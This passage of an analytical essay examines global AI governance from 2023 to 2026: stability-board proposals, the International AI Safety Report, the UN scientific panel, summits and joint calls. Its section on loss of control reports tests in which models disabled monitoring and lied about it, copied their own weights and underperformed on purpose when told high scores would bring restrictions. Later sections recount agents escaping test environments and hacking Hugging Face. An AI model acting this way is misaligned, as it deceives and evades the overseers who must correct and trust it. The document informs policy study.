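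He also warned about how AI was being financed. Investors were borrowing more to buy shares at high prices, and AI companies and large cloud providers had invested in one another, so a loss at one could spread to the rest. The Board was created to detect this kind of problem, which is close to what Borio and Lowe described in 2002.

The most unusual part of the letter concerned AI companies. After AI models had escaped from tests or misbehaved in them, Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models. *Advanced AI threatens the world’s financial system, watchdog says* (Cooban, 2026) quotes his warning that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders." Bailey asked governments to support safe release as a priority.

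Bailey was credible on this because he had no AI product to sell and his readers were colleagues who already relied on him about banks. He was less credible when he moved from cyberattacks on banks to the release of AI models, which central bankers do not supervise. The Board recognised this limit and promised only to consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

The letter's effect is hard to see. The G7's finance chiefs discussed advanced AI models on the day it came out, as Adnkronos' *G20 finance leaders kick off meeting in U.S* (2026) reports. But G7 leaders had asked them in June to look into the opportunities and risks of AI, so leaders' interest predated the letter. The statement from Asheville mostly treated AI as a source of investment and growth. It mentioned "potential financial sector" risks in a single clause and included nothing about protocols for releasing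 models. Judging by the text, disagreement with China does not explain the omission, because the four paragraphs China objected to dealt with energy trade and conflict, economic imbalances and debt.

Bailey returned to AI in his next letter, on 12 October, and the Board issued the final version of its sound practices. Safe adoption of AI in finance will stay on the Board's agenda in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). This work is useful but much narrower than what Bailey asked governments to do in August.

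### Copying the Board for AI

The best-known proposal for a similar board for technology came from *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. It called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would work through national regulators and existing standard-setters, try to prevent AI from causing international crises, and coordinate the response to any that occurred. The article also proposed a scientific body like the IPCC and a separate arrangement between the United States and China to limit the most dangerous uses.

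Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025, has since backed the idea. At the June 2026 G7 summit, he compared a proposed forum for AI standards to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026). In September he said publicly that a similar global "technology stability" body would make sense. He chaired the Board for seven years, so he knows better than most leaders what such a body can do, though he may also be biased in its favor.

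Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 and G20 counterparts. Solomon described a body that would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

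Solomon's version would test models itself, which would make it closer to the IAEA than to the Financial Stability Board. The Board coordinates national supervisors, who examine a bank's books before letting it open, but has never done this itself. A body that tested models would need technical staff, access to the models and some agreement about what happens when one fails.

A closer copy would leave the testing to national authorities, but few governments have AI authorities with powers comparable to a bank supervisor's. Such a supervisor can demand internal records, order a bank to raise capital and, as a last resort, take away its licence. The Board's 18% standard worked because officials with those powers made it binding in their own countries. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some similar powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Elsewhere, an AI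 board might agree on a sensible standard that nobody could enforce. Bailey described the same gap in his remark about missing protocols.

A board could start work anyway. An international standard can give governments a model for their first laws, and in the meantime the board could share test results and warn of incidents. Progress would depend on parliaments and on the companies' consent, so it would probably be slower than in banking.

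AI also lacks an agreed quantity to regulate. Banks already published accounts, and regulators had argued about capital ratios since the 1980s, so the Board could settle on a number in 2015. Researchers can measure how well an AI model performs particular tasks, including hacking, but regulators have no accepted figure for how safe it is. A technology board might have to begin with duties that are easier to check, such as reporting serious incidents or letting outsiders test a model before release.

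The balance of interests also differs between banking and AI. The 29 banks on the 2011 list came from about a dozen countries, and each government had reason to fear the failure of another country's bank. The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Other countries could offer access to their markets in return for safety rules, but neither the United States nor China needs their cooperation as much as bank regulators needed each other's.

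Breeden observed that the Financial Stability Board came out of the 2008 crisis, and argued that governments should not wait for a crisis to build the cooperation they need on AI. She is right that waiting would be harmful, but the 2008 crisis also persuaded leaders to give the Board its mandate and governments to accept expensive rules. A technology board set up before a crisis would have to work without that pressure.

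It would also have to choose its members. The G7 could probably agree on a board faster than the G20, which may appeal to Canada if the matter is urgent. But a G7 board would exclude China, which is a member of the Financial Stability Board. Its standards would cover American companies but not their main foreign competitors, which would give the American companies a good argument for resisting the standards.

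## Two scientific reports on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Any board that set rules for AI would need a reliable account of what AI systems can do and how they go wrong. By mid-2026 governments had two: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and a preliminary report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, chairs the Safety Report. He also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

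Bengio helped lead both, so the differences between them probably come more from their mandates, members and deadlines than from their leaders' opinions. Officially, neither body makes policy recommendations or lets governments edit its text.

### A report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of frontier AI. They supported the idea of a shared scientific account of those risks. The British government commissioned one and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

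A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, and to senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

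The government nominees gave only technical feedback. A government could object to a sentence through its nominee but, unlike at the IPCC, it could not hold up the report until the sentence changed. This saves a lot of time. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February and covers research published before December 2025. The drawback is that no government has agreed to any of the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer to that effect.

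Bengio has warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the report's contributors also include two computer scientists who have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their involvement should somewhat reassure readers who suspect that the report shares Bengio's alarm. The report also mentions a possible safeguard in which Bengio has a research interest. LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded, is trying to build AI systems that make predictions but do not act on their own.

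The International AI Safety Report had two short updates between its full editions. Its writers explained that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards. The number of AI companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but it was unclear how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

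Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD. For 2026 the number of countries fell to 29 because the United States dropped out. American officials commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version, and they gave no public reason. They may have disliked the content, but President Trump was also pulling the country out of many international bodies at the time. China, India and Saudi Arabia stayed on the list. The report didn't need American approval to be published, so the main loss was a sign of support from the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

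### The UN panel and the American vote against it

The UN panel has a more formal mandate. In 2024, an advisory board created by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended such a panel, according to the news site Common Dreams. That September, in an agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact, leaders promised both the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. Settling the details took almost another year, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

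Guterres then invited nominations and selected 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, the United Nations reported. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, argued that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

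The panel summarises research and cannot make rules, so the charge of overreach against it is weak. The charge makes more sense as a fear of what the panel might lead to, since it reports to a dialogue on governance and Guterres wants shared rules for AI.

Authoritarian governments could try to influence the panel through its members, who come from 37 countries, including Russia and Iran. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most of any country. Members serve for three years as individuals. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they say that each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Such a promise is hard to check, and it is harder to keep for a scientist whose government punishes dissent. But a government that influenced one or two members would still need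 the others to accept its views.

Companies could also have influence, since Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce are members of the panel. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for part of the panel's work. A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published an article in Tech Policy Press under a headline stating that it "does not establish its independence". The panel could answer some of this criticism by publishing each member's financial interests with the report, as WHO eventually did for its emergency advisers.

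### From the first meeting to Geneva

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to report by July. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. She described the result as "the minimum we all agree on", but the report's disclaimer refers only to a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point.

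A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before their release. The night before, the US government had allowed Anthropic to bring back its two most advanced models, which it had recently forced the company to withdraw. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's job. He argued that they would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa thought that leaving them out made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

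This restraint probably makes the panel more credible, but it also makes it somewhat less salient. That week, governments had to decide who should test frontier models, and the report gave them facts about the problem without comparing the options.

The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July, at the start of the first Global Dialogue. All 193 UN member states could take part in the two-day meeting, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first in these consultations, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic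 growth. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

Later that month, Tanner and colleagues collected opinions at a private meeting of AI policy specialists. Some called the Geneva dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would follow from it. The comments are anonymous and come from a small group, but there is good reason for the concern about what follows, because the Assembly gave the panel three years and has so far authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

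The United Nations announced that the panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The report will inform the New York meeting. In the meantime, the panel intends to write short briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether existing rules for AI work. It will not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons, because the resolution confines it to civilian uses. It also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where the military is concerned.

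### Loss of control in the two reports

Both bodies considered whether people could lose control of advanced AI. They drew on much of the same research but wrote about it very differently.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | One section of eight pages | Short passages in several sections |
| Definition | AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | None |
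| Current systems | Show early signs of the necessary abilities, but not enough of them | Sometimes violate instructions already, and nobody has reliable ways to control highly autonomous ones |
| Disagreement among experts | Ranges from "implausible" to a risk of human extinction | Not mentioned for this risk |
| Advice | Sets out trade-offs | "demands action" |

Bengio and colleagues reason that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Researchers can study each of these conditions separately.

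Researchers tested for these abilities in several experiments. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some AI models disabled a simulated monitoring system and gave false answers when questioned about it. In another experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps they would need to keep themselves running, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers, and they tended to lose track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models had shown such behaviour only in rudimentary forms and in particular laboratory settings, and that they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

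An AI system can develop a harmful tendency by accident. Researchers trained one AI agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a behavior that worked in training but was not what its designers wanted. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A dangerous model could therefore look safe enough to release, which is a serious problem for any government that relies on testing.

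Governments have the most direct influence over the setting. They can limit what an AI system may do in a power grid or a bank, even if they cannot predict how it would behave. Bengio and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce the benefits of AI, but do not say how strict the limits should be.

The United Nations report contains no comparable argument. Its main paragraph on the subject is three sentences long and cites no sources. It states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. Elsewhere, the panel cites a 2015 paper to support its statement that methods of control are underdeveloped. The statement may well be true, but a paper that old is not evidence of what researchers could do in 2026.

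The panel was also supposed to document scientific disagreement. It does so for the economy, reporting forecasts that range from almost no effect on productivity to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages. But it never mentions that some experts consider loss of control implausible, and it leaves the subject out of its list of evidence gaps. A leader who read only the UN report could reasonably think that scientists had settled the matter.

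The panel's language is stronger than the Safety Report's, although Ressa suggested at the launch that 40 people who have to agree will drift towards cautious claims. New evidence from the five months between the two reports may explain some of the difference. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found serious software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Haste and lack of space seem more likely to explain the missing sources and caveats. The panel had to cover topics from farming to deepfakes in fewer than 60 pages, while the Safety Report has about 220.

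The two also differ in how strictly they avoid giving advice. Each section of the Safety Report ends with "challenges for policymakers", which usually describe a dilemma and leave it open. The UN panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but it makes a fair number of recommendations. It writes that rules on liability and incident reporting need to change, that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift" is towards regulating the design of systems instead of individual pieces of content. It also describes a UN platform as a promising place for talks between governments and AI companies. Many experts would agree with these proposals, but Bengio defended the ban on recommendations as a way to protect the panel's evidence from politics, and unofficial recommendations weaken that protection.

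### Evidence that companies control

Researchers who study frontier AI often depend on its developers for access to the models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Most of the testing happens inside the AI companies. The UN panel writes that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

This problem affects both reports. The Safety Report's reference list marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and the passages on deception cite many of them. Independent evidence supports some of these findings. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could copy themselves, and outside groups have observed models recognising that they were being tested. The UN report has no such marks, although its account of Mythos relies heavily on Anthropic. The best support in that account comes from Mozilla,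 which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it started using advanced models to look for them.

A company may bias the evidence by hiding a dangerous result, or by exaggerating a model's power to impress investors. But a company that reports that its own model deceived its testers is giving evidence against its commercial interest, like the trade association in the earlier example. Such admissions deserve some belief, but governments can learn very little from a company's silence about a danger.

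The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel cannot demand data, so they rely on what developers and outside testers publish or agree to share. The IAEA, by contrast, can ask to see a country's nuclear accounts under a treaty. At the launch, Ressa named access for independent evaluators as one of three changes that would help fill the gaps in the evidence. Both reports would improve if governments wrote that access into law, even if their own procedures stayed the same.

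### Two reports, partly the same evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report cover many of the same subjects, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and people's growing reliance on AI. Three people worked on both: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and governments that wait may be too late. When the two reports agree, leaders therefore have much weaker evidence than two independent warnings would give them.

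Bengio's team has tried to reduce the overlap. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The writers said they wanted to complement the UN panel. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues had proposed a similar division in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They suggested that the UN run a process with broad participation while independent scientists wrote a more focused report on the risks of advanced AI.

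The UN panel's report covers so many subjects that it is shallow in places, but its breadth also makes it relevant to more governments. One passage describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. A standard chatbot improved their results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. On a later test, students who had used the standard chatbot did worse than expected, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. Another passage reports that translation software turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An education or health minister can use findings like these immediately. Most countries will never build a frontier model, and their governments might ignore a report about nothing else, much as the intended readers of the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely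 ignored it.

The speed of AI progress is a harder problem for both reports. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about three to eight times between annual reports. The February 2026 Safety Report includes a chart of how well GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, then almost a year old, performed on tasks related to copying themselves. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they were describing the systems of 2025. By August 2026, Andrew Bailey was writing to finance ministers about the problem of releasing models safely, after some had escaped from tests.

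Both bodies have chosen to publish updates more often, which helps. But each update takes time from the same unpaid or part-time experts, and leaders are more likely to miss a series of short papers than one large report. Some of what leaders need to know also changes slowly. For example, the finding that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test has remained useful through several generations of models, even though the test scores reported with it are out of date.

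### Copying the climate panel

Politicians and AI researchers have proposed an "IPCC for AI" for years. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron of France and Justin Trudeau of Canada announced plans for an International Panel on AI modelled on the climate body. The United States objected, and in 2020 the project became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group that ran expert projects. Bremmer and Suleyman's 2023 proposal also included an IPCC-style panel.

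Like the IPCC, the UN panel was created by governments, reviews existing research, and is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The main difference is that governments do not approve the panel's summary. Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He said "the truth gets distorted" when facts, which scientists should establish, are mixed with preferences, which governments should negotiate at the Global Dialogue.

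The IPCC's record supports him only in part. Governments have cut true statements from its summaries, but Mach and colleagues found that most summaries became clearer under review. The 1995 sentence on human influence also had political force because even oil producers had accepted it. No government has accepted any sentence in either AI report, so any government can praise the science in general and ignore inconvenient findings.

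A stronger argument against copying the IPCC is that its full assessments take five to eight years. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do doubled every seven months, it would grow almost 400-fold in five years. The current dispute over the IPCC's timetable also shows how a few governments can delay an assessment even when nobody has challenged the science. The United States and China, which produce almost all frontier models, would each have a strong reason to delay AI assessments in the same way.

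An AFP reporter at the launch raised the opposite objection, arguing that the IPCC had described climate change for decades without enough effect, and asked whether the AI panel should tell governments what to do. But the IPCC's reports had their clearest effect where someone else turned them into a proposal, as Britain's climate advisers did with the net-zero target. The AI panel has the Global Dialogue for that, but so far the dialogue only discusses AI and doesn't have to decide anything.

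Governments could get some of the benefits of approval without the delay. The panel could finish its report alone, and governments at the dialogue could then agree on a short statement listing the findings they accept. A country that refused would have to do so publicly. Such a statement could cause a dispute, as happened in 2018 when governments fought over whether to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, but the dispute would come after the scientists had published.

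### Who has used the reports

Guterres has made the most visible use of the UN report. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) quotes him telling governments at the launch, "Do not wait." He said the panel's assessment was going to every government that morning, and that "we can no longer say we did not know." He proposed the panel's members and wants the UN to play a larger part in governing AI, so his advocacy is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

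The 2026 edition of the Safety Report opens with forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister. Both had reasons to promote it, since Britain provides most of the report's secretariat and India was about to host an AI summit where the report would be presented. Vaishnaw's foreword connects safety with fair access to computing power and data, which was India's priority. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* presents the findings and names Australia's adviser, Liming Zhu, but announces no policy based on the report.

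California offers a clearer case. In June 2025, experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI cited the Safety Report in their recommendations. That September, the state passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Safety Report was one of many sources for the recommendations, and Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer helped write both documents, so they could have brought the ideas themselves. Still, national advisers had carried findings on ozone and climate to leaders in much the same way.

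Participants at the specialists' meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the two reports had helped different forums agree on a common list of AI risks. If so, the reports have had the kind of influence Agrawala credited to the IPCC, which shaped what people accepted as settled before they negotiated. A president or prime minister who has based a decision on either report is much harder to find. Both reports are recent, and laws often come years after an assessment.

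Somebody in each capital would also have to do what Newsom's experts did. The UK AI Security Institute could do it for a British prime minister, since its staff test models and help produce the Safety Report. Few other leaders have such advisers. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

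## Leaders' meetings and calls on AI, 2023 to 2026

Bengio's team timed the first two full editions of the Safety Report for the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi, the third and fourth in a series of leaders' meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Over the four summits, attention moved from AI's dangers to its economic benefits. It returned quickly to the dangers in the second half of 2026, when leaders issued two joint calls for tighter control of frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of either call.

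### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, planned the Bletchley meeting around the worst risks of frontier AI. Few other leaders came. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other G7 leader there, while the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and China sent a vice-minister. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China both signed the meeting's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

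| Summit | Hosts | Leaders present | Signatories of the main text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | A handful | 28 countries and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | A small group, meeting online | 10 countries and the European Union |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Many | 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union |
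| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 20 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations |

Companies made the promise that was easiest to check. At Seoul, 16 of them, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish by the next summit how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk would stop them from releasing a model. Most did, though some were late.

By the Paris summit, the emphasis had shifted from safety to investment and opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron called it an "action" summit and announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*), but for different reasons. Vance attacked heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the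 statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

At the New Delhi summit, Narendra Modi's government focused on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was voluntary and dealt only lightly with frontier risks. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The declaration required little of governments, so the longer list of signatories is poor evidence that they agreed more than before.

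The G7's AI commitments also shifted away from risks. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 AI commitments from the 2018 summit as dealing with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI. The first figure seems too high, since the 2018 list includes promises to retrain workers and to help small companies use AI. But the shift seems too large for classification alone to explain. The network of AI safety institutes that governments set up after the Seoul summit has also since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

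### Lunch at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last day they had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts it as the second formal session with private companies at a G7 summit. The first was with internet executives in 2011.

Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models. The company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). This showed the other leaders that Washington could suddenly cut off their countries' access. Macron's guests included the head of an AI company from each G7 country and from India, which Bitter takes as a sign that none of the other G7 members wanted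 to depend on the United States.

The leaders agreed to share data, support impartial evaluations and work towards common methods of assessing AI models. They also asked an existing G7 group of cyber experts to share more information in light of recent frontier models. Tanner and colleagues describe more detailed promises about children, including joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also note that the leaders' texts never mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's own effort since 2023 to guide AI developers.

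Leaders at Evian worried about being cut off from AI as well as about what it might do, and much of the follow-up was about access. Macron said he expected progress within weeks on opening American models to other countries, and Bitter cites reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme.

### September in New York

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN general debate, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together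 when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eighteen were national leaders, including two from Finland. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Mark Carney of Canada and Friedrich Merz of Germany were the only leaders of G7 countries to sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain's absence was a little surprising, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20.

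Two days later the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, arranged the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council had discussed AI more generally before. United Nations records show that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke at its September 2025 debate. The 2026 meeting was for ministers, although more than a hundred leaders came to New York for the general debate.

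The Council had recent incidents to consider. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Council heard briefings from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Yoshua Bengio, for the UN panel.

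Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance.

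Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but argued that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and work by consensus. Russia's UN mission also objected to the Council as a forum, arguing that Western countries dominated it and so might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else (RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, 2026).

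These positions leave little chance of creating the institution that Støre and Stubb proposed. The United States opposes the idea in principle, and Russia's insistence on consensus would let any government block it. China favours global governance but has been building its own organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional base in Shanghai. The previous month, 34 other countries had joined the United States in a statement that favoured growth. The two powers may find it easier to deal with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, which could matter more than a broad declaration that neither country signs.

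### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The Paris Call is more specific than Støre and Stubb's. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. AI developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. However, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines and no level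 of risk at which a company must stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

The French and Dutch governments published copies of the declaration that list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves it out. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

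Both calls stayed open for new signatures, which is why news reports give different totals.

| Date in 2026 | Støre–Stubb Call | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | |
| 9 November | | 6 countries, 10 companies |
| 10 November | | 9 countries, 9 companies |
| 20 November | 32 countries and the European Commission | 17 countries, 10 companies |
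| 23 November | | 18 leaders, 11 heads of AI companies |

The first six countries to sign the Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. The last figures in the table come from Macron.

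### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 representatives attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026), but few leaders seem to have attended. Norway and Finland were due to send ministers and the United States a senior diplomat, and Macron spoke in a recorded video.

Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Grenada Chronicle. At the close of the summit he also made a more modest request, that they "begin discussions" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that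 countries could use the framework to build their own AI safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

Mottley spoke for countries that buy AI and have little say in how companies make it. She agreed that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. Many poorer countries would struggle even to notice such an attack. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

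The participants issued a call to action urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### What 135 leaders can show

Three days before the Bridgetown summit, Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Only 113 leaders spoke in the general debate, so Gill may have used "leaders" to mean anyone who spoke for a country, or counted speeches at other events that week.

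The trend is still convincing, and almost all of the rise since 2017 came in the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the total could include both a president who asks for cheaper access to AI and one who fears losing control of it.

Signing a statement takes a little more commitment than mentioning a subject. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed Støre and Stubb's Call, about a quarter of the number that had raised AI in the debate. Only 17 had signed the more demanding Paris Call, partly because it was 11 days old, but also because governments had more to consider before signing it.

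### Why leaders turned to AI in 2026

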